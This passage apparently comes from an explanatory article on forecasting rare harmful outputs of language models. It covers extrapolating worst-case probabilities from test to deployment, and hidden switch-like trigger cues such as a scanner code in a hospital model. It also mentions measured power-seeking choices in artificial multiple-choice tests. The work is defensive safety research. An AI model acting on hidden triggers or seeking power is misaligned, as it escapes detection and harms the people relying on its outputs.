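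Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers found that −log₁₀ Q(n) often falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If this continues, it will be 2.25 for the worst request in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, giving probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest values in the test.

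Most of the forecasts were of how likely a model was to produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword about dangerous substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were. Forecasts of misaligned choices, such as seeking power, were also fairly accurate, but these came from artificial multiple-choice questions.

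Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. They do not study what happens when users change their requests, and they warn that a small test may not reach the extreme values that matter.

That last limit is especially serious for a cue that works like a switch. If none of 1,000 test reports contains the scanner code, the ten highest values all come from ordinary reports. Extrapolating from them would estimate the highest value among 100,000 ordinary reports. But reports with the code could form a separate group with far higher values, which might be impossible to predict from the ordinary ones. The method works best when rare failures are extreme versions of common near-failures.

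### Which cue causes the output

Even an accurate estimate gives only the frequency of an output, not its cause. If the hospital learned that its language model assigns a very high risk of disease to one report in 1,000, the cause could be the scanner code, several different cues, or patients who are very ill.

The methods differ in how much they help someone find what the triggering inputs have in common. Importance sampling produces inputs that trigger the output, which a person could read and compare. Activation extrapolation and the method by Parulekar and Liu produce activations, which people can't read as text. Jones and colleagues can show the worst requests from their test, but not the even worse ones they forecast.

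Wu and Hilton argue that people may not always need to know the cause. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, further training could lower it directly, even when nobody can find a triggering input. This makes sense for outputs that are always unacceptable, such as instructions for a weapon. But a report of disease is often correct, so training the model to give fewer would also suppress true diagnoses. The hospital wants to prevent these reports only when the scanner code causes them, so it would have to identify the code first.
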